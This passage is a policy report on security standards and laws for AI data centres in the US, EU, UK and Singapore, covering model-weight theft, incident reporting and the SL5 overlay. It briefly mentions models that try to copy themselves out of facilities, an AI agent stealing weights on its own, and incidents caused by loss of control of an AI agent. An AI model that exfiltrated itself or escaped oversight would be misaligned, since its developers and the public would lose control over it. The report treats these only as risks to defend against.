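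Work on the excluded areas has begun. NIST (2026) held a workshop on 22 and 23 July, just before it published the draft, with sessions on OT, construction, supply chains and personnel. Tomlinson presented a framework for an AI data centre security standard there. NIST describes the workshop as part of its effort to develop such standards. IAPS had also called for them.

Comments on the draft by Guo and Tomlinson closed on 25 September. By early December, NIST did not appear to have published either the comments or a revised version. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST has announced plans to adapt its general incident-response guidance to cover attacks on AI models, training data and the infrastructure that supports them. It is also considering a second part on misuse and malfunctions, and a review of which logs investigators need. If carried out, this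 work could supply the common names for AI incidents that the Foundation for American Innovation found missing.

Other standards cover the AI systems that run in a data centre. Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, describes a planned set of NIST overlays for language models and other AI software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors how to assess developers against the industry group's own list of AI controls. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body has set requirements for the computing platforms that host AI, in data centres and elsewhere. An operator that also wants to protect its pumps and doors has to combine several documents. *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*,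 from the industry association TIA, recommends this approach because no single standard covers every situation.

### What SL5 would require

The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues goes further than any of these and also covers buildings, staff and suppliers. The group wants AI developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore deals with measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips.

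The protected network would have no outside connections. Within it, the most capable models would stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave would be confined to a single facility and run only code that the developer had tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers could not write and run code interactively in the enclaves. They could work faster in the rest of the network, where AI models would also run research experiments in confined environments.

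The rooms would follow American government rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding to contain stray signals, double doors that admit one person at a time, and no wireless devices. Windows would be allowed only where safety codes require them. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. If secret material is stored in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes, so a remote campus would need guards on site.

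These rules would make it very hard to train one model across several sites. Any transfer too large for the enclave's outgoing limit would have to go by courier on encrypted drives, which might take a day. In an ordinary training run, accelerators exchange results at every step. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might manage with one exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative.

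They have in mind a developer that gets most of the value from its models by using them internally to automate AI research. Such a developer could accept a network without outside connections more easily than a company that earns its money from millions of users.

Some of the requirements can't be met today. The draft calls for accelerators that protect their own memory even if an attacker controls the server around them, but in Nvidia's Blackwell generation that protection still depends on the server's central processor. All data from outside would have to be checked for poisoned content, but no known method reliably detects poisoning by a skilled attacker. The group also doubts whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

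RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. RAND thinks it is possible to build highly secure ones now with proven technology, if users accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where these restrictions are less of a problem than in a public chatbot.

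### Who would certify SL4 or SL5?

At the July workshop, RAND presented an SL3 standard and the SL5 Task Force presented its overlay. The programme included no standard or overlay for SL4. An operator aiming for SL4 can still use RAND's 2024 recommendations, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, but they are less precise than an overlay that an assessor could check point by point.

Any operator that claims to meet SL5 is claiming to meet an unfinished standard. The draft is version 0.1 and leaves out many necessary controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. It also makes the company's chief security officer or site security manager responsible for accrediting the facility, whereas the government rules that the group adapted give this job to a government official. A company has an interest in passing its own facility, so customers would be right to ask who else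 has checked it.

Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies contributed to the draft, though according to the acknowledgements this does not imply endorsement. Their participation is evidence that developers take SL5 seriously, but it does not show that any of them has reached it.

### Would an overlay be enough?

The Foundation for American Innovation says the existing standards have proved effective in the settings they were designed for, and proposes adapting them to training clusters through overlays instead of starting again. Lee also recommends putting existing research and standards into practice. Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay partly because organisations with high security needs already use SP 800-53 and would quickly see what SL5 adds.

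The recorded losses support this view. NIST's moderate baseline already requires operators to keep an alternate storage site far enough from the main one and to test their backups. The South Korean storage system that burned in Daejeon had no outside copy, so it would have failed an ordinary control that isn't specific to AI. The attackers who ruined CloudNordic reached its backups, a weakness that existing controls also address. Following the current standards properly would have helped operators like these more than a new standard would.

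In a study of how governments could strengthen AI developers' security, RAND warns that excessive requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out. It also reports doubts about self-regulation, since competitors have an incentive to spend too little on security. An overlay is a reasonable compromise because it adds requirements only where AI differs from other computing.

But an overlay can close a gap only if a workable measure exists. Operators can already encrypt checkpoints, isolate the management plane, require two people to approve a deletion and shield a room, so better-written controls would help there. Inspecting traffic between accelerators at full speed and reliably detecting poisoned data are unsolved problems. Accelerators that protect their own memory may take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues urge operators to approach manufacturers while the designs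 can still change. Until such products exist, an overlay can at most require substitutes, such as a lower limit on outgoing data.

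## United States law: many partial duties and no single regime

No federal law sets a minimum level of security for AI data centres in the United States. An operator's duties depend on whom it serves, who invests in it, which equipment it buys and whether it is publicly traded. An operator that rents accelerators to private customers and has no federal contracts may have few security duties, even if its site cost $40 billion.

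Some rules require a company to protect its systems, some require it to report incidents to the government, and some require only public disclosure. The table separates these duties because a company can report an attack on time and still have had poor defences.

| Who has the duty | Source of the duty | Protect? | Report to the government? | Disclose publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors with sensitive information | Procurement rules | Yes | Cyber incidents, within 72 hours | No |
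| Publicly traded companies | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No | No separate report | Material incidents, within four business days |
| Companies that run the high-voltage grid | NERC standards | Yes | Yes, some attacks within an hour | No |
| Exporters of advanced chips | Export licences | If the licence requires it | If the licence requires it | No |
| Foreign investors | National security review | If the government makes it a condition | Some deals, in advance | No |
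| Large frontier developers | California's SB 53 | According to their own published plan | Some incidents, usually within 15 days | The plan |
| Critical infrastructure companies | CIRCIA, not yet in force | No | Incidents within 72 hours, ransom payments within 24 | No |

### Where data centres fall among the 16 sectors

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. The federal government divides it into 16 sectors: energy, dams, nuclear facilities, water, food and farming, health, emergency services, transport, communications, information technology (IT), finance, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defence industry, government buildings and commercial premises.

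Data centres have no sector of their own. Most fit best in IT, because hosting and cloud computing are IT services. A site where telecoms networks connect may also belong to communications, and a bank's own data centre to financial services. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* warns that the sectors overlap and that the government defines them inconsistently.

Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector mainly gives operators access to help. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, lists incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free of charge. Designation also affects which industries federal agencies prioritise when resources are short. It does not in itself require an operator to secure its premises or report a breach. Banks and nuclear plants have binding security duties because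 other laws give regulators power over them. The IT sector has no comparable main regulator, so even the separate AI sector that a non-profit group proposed in August 2026 would create no security duties without further rules.

That month, the White House removed data centres and advanced cloud services from its list of critical and emerging technologies, according to CNews. Agencies use that list when they set research funding, draft export controls and screen foreign investment. The change did not affect the 16 sectors.

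### CIRCIA: 72 hours and 24 hours

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will use the sectors to help decide who has to report attacks. Its duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finalising it (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and other organisations may do so voluntarily.

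The details below come from the proposal, CISA (2024), and may change. A company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred, so the deadline would not start while an intruder goes unnoticed. A company that pays a ransom would have to report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to need an incident report.

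Suppose an operator finds its checkpoints locked at noon on Monday and pays the ransom at noon on Tuesday. It could report the payment by noon on Wednesday and the incident by noon on Thursday, or cover both in one report by noon on Thursday. It would also have to send updates until it told CISA the incident was over.

An incident would be substantial if it had any of these effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems
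- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, hosting company or other supplier

The proposal counts industrial controls as information systems, so an attack through the cooling controls could qualify. Copying model weights would probably qualify as a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if every machine kept running and nobody was hurt. A drone strike is a harder case because most of the proposal deals with hacking. But the proposal defines an incident as an "occurrence" that endangers an information system without lawful authority, which, read literally, could include an explosion in a server hall.

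Unauthorised access through a supplier would be reportable even if it caused no further harm. If the intruder behind the unknown management-plane account described earlier had got in through a hacked maintenance company, the operator would probably have to report it. If the intruder had gained the same powers by stealing a password directly from an administrator, the operator would first have to judge whether the access amounted to a substantial loss of confidentiality.

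The report would include the location of the affected systems, the flaws the attackers exploited, the defences in place and samples of any malicious software. CISA would learn how well the company had protected itself, but the proposal does not require any particular defences. If a company failed to report, CISA could request information and then issue a subpoena. It could also refer the company to the officials who decide whether to exclude it from federal contracts.

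### Would an AI data centre have to report?

The proposal has no criterion specifically for data centres. A company in one of the 16 sectors would have to report if it was too large to count as a small business or met one of several other criteria. The Small Business Administration counts a company that hosts data as small if its average annual revenue is no more than $40 million. A site that rented out 100,000 B200s at the November price would earn that much in less than two days.

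A smaller operator would still have to report if it knowingly supplied IT services to the federal government, directly or through a reseller. It would have to report all its substantial incidents, including those that affected only private customers. The duty would also cover makers of OT and companies that sell or maintain certain critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges. CISA could therefore learn of an attack on a company that makes cooling controllers even if no data centre had noticed a problem.

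Most large AI data centres would probably fall under the rule. A developer that trains models only for its own use could more easily argue that it is outside the IT sector, but CISA reads the sectors broadly. It believes they include the "overwhelming majority" of American entities, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. CISA estimated that about 316,000 entities would have to report (Mondaq, 2026).

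In a shared facility, the operator and the tenant might both have to report the same intrusion. Participants at CISA's public meetings in 2026 warned that the broad definition of an incident could flood the agency with low-value information, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). CISA asked them for specific wording and objective criteria but promised no changes.

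The case for broad reporting is that one victim's report can help to warn others. In its proposal, CISA cites research by the security company Bitsight, which found that owners were nearly five times as likely to fix a flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. Some of that difference may arise because CISA issues alerts about flaws that owners would have fixed quickly anyway. Clearer criteria would save work, but limiting the rule to incidents that interrupt service would exclude most espionage.

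### What a federal contract requires

Companies that work for the government have much clearer duties to protect information. A standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. They must follow NIST's SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements, and report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours. In November 2025 the department began adding to its contracts a certification programme that requires outside assessments for some contractors instead of self-assessments. Civilian agencies that buy cloud services use a separate approval programme, FedRAMP, with controls from NIST's SP 800-53.

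These requirements apply to systems that handle the government's information. If a developer keeps defence data in one system and trains its commercial model in another, the contract may not require any protection for the second. SP 800-171 also deals mainly with secrecy, so a contractor could meet it and still recover slowly from ransomware or sabotage.

Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to build it into procurement rules. The framework is to cover model weights, insiders, tampering and the supply chain. It could give developers a binding federal duty to protect the weights themselves, but only if they want to sell to the department.

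### What investors learn about an attack

A 2023 SEC rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The disclosure must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details if publishing them would hinder the company's response. The Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

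Companies also have to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risks. The rule sets no minimum standard for their security, though investors may punish a company that reports a serious breach.

A large company may not consider an expensive attack material. Losing 100,000 B200s for a day costs about $22.8 million at the rental price used earlier, which is about 0.003% of revenue for a company with $700 billion in annual revenue. A theft of weights could still be material if it threatened the company's competitive position or reputation, but the company itself makes the first judgement about materiality.

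The duty also depends on whether the company has publicly traded shares or bonds. A developer that does might have to tell the public within days that a model was stolen, while one that doesn't could stay silent about the loss of an equally valuable model. OpenAI was privately owned at the time of its 2023 breach, so this rule would not have required it to disclose the breach.

### The grid and its largest customers

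NERC's security standards require companies that own or operate the high-voltage grid and large power stations to control access to important systems, vet staff, manage software updates and plan for attacks. The companies must also report a successful attack on certain systems within an hour of identifying it. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

A data centre is normally a customer of the grid, so the standards do not apply to it unless, for example, its operator owns high-voltage equipment or sells large amounts of power from its own plant. Strict security rules may cover the electricity company's control room, but no comparable rules cover the backup power controls in an ordinary data centre.

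The events in Virginia showed that those controls can affect the wider grid. In September 2025, NERC issued an alert recommending how electricity companies should study, connect and operate large loads, meaning customers that draw a great deal of power. It has also considered registering some of these customers directly, which would let it set standards for them.

Electricity companies can pass such requirements on to data centres in their connection agreements. An agreement might require a site to stay connected during a short voltage dip. That would reduce the danger from ordinary faults, but an intruder who could change the site's protection settings could still disconnect it. Protecting against sabotage would also require security requirements for those settings.

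### Equipment, investors and access to data

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecoms and video equipment as an important part of a system. The manufacturers include Huawei and ZTE. The ban applies even if the company uses the equipment for work unrelated to the contract. The Federal Communications Commission also keeps a list of equipment that cannot receive the approval new devices need before they can be sold in the United States.

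These restrictions cover named companies and types of product. They do not require a private operator to trace the firmware in every pump controller or power unit. An operator without federal business may also be able to keep older equipment that a government contractor would have to remove.

Foreign investment can trigger a wider security review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign takeovers and some smaller investments. WilmerHale also advises developers to check whether their land is close to a listed military site or inside a covered port, because CFIUS can review some property deals there. Infrastructure at the landing point of an undersea cable can also make an investment reviewable. CFIUS can approve a deal on conditions, such as keeping the investor away from sensitive systems. It would not review a wholly American site, even if that site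 had weaker security.

Since 2025, the Justice Department's Data Security Program has restricted access to large collections of Americans' personal data by people and companies linked to China, Russia and four other countries. A collection of health data counts as large if it covers more than 10,000 people. A company may still sign some contracts with suppliers, employees and investors linked to these countries if it meets CISA's security requirements.

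Health privacy law also requires a hospital, and a cloud company that stores its patients' records, to protect those records. In the earlier example of a hospital that rents accelerators, the patients' data could therefore have stronger legal protection than the developer's model on the same server.

### Chips abroad and the requirements dropped in 2025

Companies need a licence to export advanced accelerators to many countries, and the Commerce Department can attach security conditions. In November 2025 it authorised exports to G42, the company leading Stargate UAE, and to Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and had to meet security and reporting requirements. These export conditions would not apply to the same chips in a US data centre.

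The Biden administration had planned broader rules. Its 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report how they protected their weights, and to make owners of very large computing clusters report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. All five sites in the earlier ranking have far more capacity than that.

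President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule requiring regular reports. In May, two days before most of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule was due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind it. The rule would have set security standards for some foreign data centres receiving American chips and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In July, Trump revoked an order for AI data centres to be built on federal land, which included security requirements for the companies building them.

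Most of these requirements had not yet taken full effect, so the repeals removed few working protections. But they ended the most direct federal attempt to find out how developers guarded their model weights. Reporting would not have stopped a thief, but officials could have used it to compare companies and identify those with the weakest security before an attack.

### Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt?

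Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's AI safety transparency law, on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The run on 100,000 H100s described earlier would perform about three times that many if the chips worked at 40% of their maximum speed. Some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

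*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, within 15 days of discovery if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Espionage that copies the weights but hurts nobody does not meet the injury condition.

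Developers also have to report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The law counts intangible property, so model weights could qualify. But the incident must also involve a frontier model that helps create certain weapons, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a person copied a $2 billion model, the theft would not normally meet that condition. Theft by an AI agent acting on its own might, although lawyers could dispute whether copying a file causes a "loss" when the owner still has the original.

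SB 53 deals more with protecting model weights than with reporting their theft. Large developers must publish and follow a plan that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law does not prescribe a security level, so a modest plan is easier to comply with than an ambitious one. Developers can redact details for reasons such as cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security, but they must explain what type of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

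California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A false statement about the plan can also be a violation, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. These duties fall on the developer, so a company that only owns the building and rents out the accelerators does not have to publish a plan or report a theft under the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required a report within 72 hours if a theft of weights provided evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline but, like SB 53, appears to require a report of stolen weights only if the theft causes death or injury.

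Illinois's SB 315 also deals with frontier developers. A developer would have to check how SB 315 defines an incident, because an exemption in California does not apply in Illinois.

Under CIRCIA, the government could learn of more harmless-looking thefts than under California's law, because the proposed definition of a reportable incident includes a substantial loss of confidentiality even without any injury. Until that definition takes effect, a developer with no relevant contract or publicly traded shares may have no legal duty to tell anyone that a spy has copied its model.

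## The law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore

In the European Union, a data centre company has to report the theft of its trade secrets, which can include model weights, even if the theft harms nobody and every machine keeps running. The duty comes from NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity, and a 2024 regulation that fills in its details. The United Kingdom and Singapore have newer measures that also name data centres, but their security duties do not appear to have taken effect yet.

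| | EU: NIS2 | UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Singapore: Digital Infrastructure Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres covered | Those that serve other organisations, if the company is medium-sized or large | 1 MW or more, or 10 MW if only the owner uses the site | 10 MW or more |
| Required measures | A detailed list | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures, with details to follow | Physical and cyber security, recovery plans, with details to follow |
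| What to report | Outages, break-ins, malicious data breaches, theft of trade secrets, large losses | Incidents that have, or could have had, a significant impact | Cyber incidents and disruptions that later rules will specify |
| Deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report a month later | 24 hours and 72 hours | Not yet announced |
| Regulator | A national authority | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) |
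| Highest fine | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore |

The limit in each case is the higher of the two amounts. The EU figure applies to large companies, and member states may set a higher one. A first warning within 24 hours would reach the authorities two days earlier than a report under CIRCIA, the American proposal.

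### In-house data centres and size thresholds

NIS2 defines a data centre service as structures for housing, connecting and operating computer and network equipment, together with their power distribution and environmental control, so the regulated service includes cooling and backup power. But according to the directive's introduction, the term should not apply to a data centre that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. Introductions to directives are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

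An AI developer that trains models in its own building may therefore fall outside this category. If Colossus 2 were in Europe, it would probably fall inside, because SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and Cursor. Meta's Prometheus would look like an in-house site, but Meta would still have to protect it, because NIS2 also covers social networks and requires covered companies to secure all the systems they use for their operations. The exemption matters most for a developer with no other regulated business. Such a developer might count as a cloud provider if it sells access to its models over the internet, but legislators agreed on that definition before such services were common.

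The rules cover a data centre company only if it also has at least 50 employees, or annual turnover and total assets that both exceed €10 million. An AI data centre can run with few staff, but its machines alone would normally put it over the asset threshold.

The British bill's thresholds are based on electrical capacity instead. According to the UK government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, the bill would cover sites with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt. Rated IT load is the power a site can supply to its computing equipment in normal operation. The bill would cover enterprise data centres, which serve only their owner, from 10 megawatts. At the density planned for the underground campus in Al Ain, almost 600 kilowatts a rack, two racks would pass the first threshold and 17 would pass the second.

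A data centre's electrical capacity is a reasonable guide to how many people an outage could affect, but a poor guide to the value of what a thief could copy, because a frontier model fits on a single storage drive. A developer could keep its checkpoints at a 5-megawatt in-house site, where the bill's data centre rules would not apply. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would have let Ofcom include smaller sites if an incident there was likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026), but that test also suits outages better than thefts.

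The government's own example shows a similar difficulty. In July 2022, two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave. Most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. Hospitals often run their own data centres, usually far smaller than 10 megawatts. The trust would have duties as a healthcare provider, but the new category would add none for a small in-house site.

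Singapore's security rules start at 10 megawatts. They also cover cloud providers that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over three years. A 5-megawatt site that rents out servers would have security duties in Britain, and in the EU if its owner was big enough. In Singapore, unless its owner passed the revenue threshold, it would mainly have to meet energy-efficiency rules, which start at 3 megawatts.

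### What operators have to put in place

A directive such as NIS2 sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 applies directly and lists the measures that cloud and data centre companies must take. Companies must keep backups on a different network from the original system, far enough away to survive a disaster at the main site, and test whether they can restore them. These rules address the weaknesses behind the losses at CloudNordic and in the Daejeon fire.

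Companies also have to keep the network they use for administration separate from the one that runs their services, which would make it harder for an intruder to reach the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs). They have to check the background of staff in certain roles, as far as national law allows. They also have to protect the site's perimeter, power and cooling. Senior managers have to approve and oversee the measures, and member states must make it possible to hold them liable.

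The list is more specific than the duties in Britain or Singapore, but a company can omit some measures that it considers inapplicable or unworkable if it records its reasons. The list does not mention accelerators, checkpoints or limits on outgoing data. An operator could comply and still let one administrator delete every checkpoint, much as it could under the general standards.

Physical attacks fall into a gap between two EU directives. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted on the same day as NIS2, covers sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. It requires critical companies to assess these risks, protect their sites and report serious disruptions within 24 hours. Member states can designate data centre companies as critical, but Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from nearly all of these duties and from the directive's supervision. The exemption was meant to avoid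 regulating the same companies twice, since NIS2 also covers the physical surroundings of computer systems.

Data centres still have some physical protection despite the exemption. A company designated as a critical entity also comes under the stricter form of NIS2 supervision, whatever its size. But NIS2 is mainly a cybersecurity law, and its measures barely address attackers with explosives or drones. Member states may add stricter rules. The resilience directive does apply to electricity companies, so it can protect a data centre indirectly, for example by requiring the owner of pylons like those burned in Berlin to plan for sabotage.

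British operators would have to take measures to manage risks, prevent incidents and limit their effects. Later regulations and a code of practice would specify what this requires. Mondaq advises operators to start now by working out which systems they could isolate during an attack, how quickly, and what minimum service they could maintain. Ministers could also order a company to take particular steps for national security, and those orders would override other legal requirements.

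### Duties for suppliers

The British bill would let regulators designate important suppliers and bring them under the same regime. According to Mondaq, these could include companies that provide specialist cooling, power management or security. Regulators could then require such companies to improve their protection, which a data centre operator can only request. The power would be most useful where one supplier can connect remotely to many sites.

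The EU has gone further with equipment makers. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, followed by a final report. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that these duties apply to manufacturers anywhere in the world if they sell the product in the EU.

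If attackers exploited another flaw like the one in MegaRAC, or a flaw in a cooling controller, the product's maker might therefore have to warn the European authorities within a day of learning of it. Most of the act's requirements for designing secure products do not start until December 2027.

### When a stolen model has to be reported

Under the implementing regulation, an incident is significant, and therefore reportable, if it has caused or could cause the theft of the company's trade secrets. The company must report such an incident even without proof that a file was taken. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unreleased model weights should normally qualify. A company that had left its weights unprotected could argue that they were not a trade secret, but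 it would be admitting negligence to its regulator.

A data centre company also has to report any of the following:

- a complete outage of a data centre service, however short
- limited availability for more than an hour
- a suspected malicious breach of the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data related to the service
- a breach of physical access to the site
- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower

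The financial threshold is very low for AI computing. If 100,000 B200s stood idle, the operator would lose more than €500,000 in rent in less than an hour. An operator of that size could rarely argue that a serious attack was too small to report.

The trade-secret rule helps less in a shared facility, because it covers only the reporting company's own secrets. If a thief copies a tenant's weights, the operator has not lost its own trade secret. The rule on malicious data breaches may still apply, but an operator and its regulator could disagree about whether a tenant's files are data "related to" the service. With confidential computing, the operator may not know what the thief took.

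All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Mondaq cites an IBM survey in which British organisations that did not use AI and automation for security took an average of 168 days to identify a breach. A company that discovered a theft after that long and reported it the next morning would still meet the deadline, although the thief would have had the model for almost half a year. Short deadlines help other potential victims only if companies also look for intruders.

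### Article 55 and the developer's duty

The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap for in-house sites because it regulates the developer, whoever owns the building. Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The hypothetical run on 100,000 H100s would use about thirty times that many.

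Developers of these models must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty also covers infrastructure outside Europe, so a developer that trains a model in Indiana and offers it in the EU has to protect it in Indiana. NIS2 would not normally apply to a building there. Article 55 is harder to apply to a model that its developer never releases in the EU, even though unreleased models may attract the most determined spies.

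"Adequate" is vague, so the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers state which attackers their protection is meant to stop. The list must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. A draft from March 2025 had set RAND's SL3 as a minimum. The final version dropped the label but kept roughly the same attackers. A developer must also prepare for foreign intelligence services if it "expects" them, and a leading developer would find it hard to claim that it doesn't.

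The chapter also says developers should keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and restrict and inspect physical access to data centres. It suggests confidential computing for weights in use. Developers should guard against models that try to copy themselves out of the facility, and have outsiders test their security. They may use other measures if those achieve the same goal. The security commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

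Under the code, developers who sign should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the company, within five days. That is ten days sooner than California's SB 53 requires, and the code also covers thefts that hurt nobody. But the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention stolen weights. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A developer that has not signed the code could argue that a theft with no visible effects meets none of these conditions.

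Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by Article 55 and has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

The European Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026. That month, it sent developers requests for information about their security practices. Such a request does not imply that a developer has broken the law, but a developer that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine. A developer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents and test models, but the act gives it no general power to inspect a developer's data centres, so it would have to judge physical security, such as the perimeter fence at a site in Indiana, largely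 from documents.

### The British bill's last stages

The British government introduced its bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It later reached report stage in the House of Lords, where members debate and vote on changes, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. In October, peers defeated the government in two votes because they wanted regular reviews of the law and a register of foreign powers that threaten British cybersecurity.

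MPs debated the bill again in late November. By early December, it did not appear to have received royal assent, the formal approval that makes a bill law. Even after assent, the data centre duties would start only when ministers made further regulations. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce the duties in stages and consult on technical thresholds. The compliance website compliancehub.wiki expects most of the duties to take effect around 2028. An operator would have three months from its designation to register with Ofcom.

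A Lords committee called the bill's new requirements a useful baseline but said their scope was limited, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). Even so, regulating a few companies could cover much of the data centre market. The government says ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two thirds of its working capacity.

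The March factsheet's definition of a reportable incident includes incidents that "could have had" a significant impact on a data centre's systems or service. Mondaq reads this as covering failed ransomware attacks and pre-positioning. In an amendment published by UK Parliament, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words to narrow the definition to incidents with an actual or likely impact.

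Her change is defensible because, as with CIRCIA, a broad definition could flood the regulator with reports of little value. But catching an intruder before any damage occurs can reveal a method that the same group is using elsewhere. The government has left the meaning of "significant" to later regulations. In September, it also widened the information that companies must consider when deciding whether to report, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

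The July attack on Hugging Face led the government to add a clause on AI agents to the bill. On 19 October, it tabled an amendment to help it find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller objects in *Cyber security* that a company can't lose oversight it never had. He also reports that a minister, asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, said he might have to reply in writing. The clause could become relevant to AI data centres if operators let agents restart servers or move computing jobs.

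A British operator hit by ransomware may eventually have to file a second set of reports. The government plans to put its payment ban and the requirement to report ransomware within 72 hours into a separate National Security Bill. Victims would also have to report again after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). The government had earlier considered requiring a licence before any payment. Under the new plan, victims outside the ban would disclose a payment only after making it, so officials could not stop it in advance.

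### Security in return for electricity

Britain is also using scarce electricity to obtain better security. On 28 October 2026, the government published the Data Centre Covenant, which sets five tests. The first four cover energy costs, local communities, the environment, and jobs and British suppliers. To pass the fifth, on security, a data centre should help provide secure computing for public services, share information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre, and exceed baseline cyber standards.

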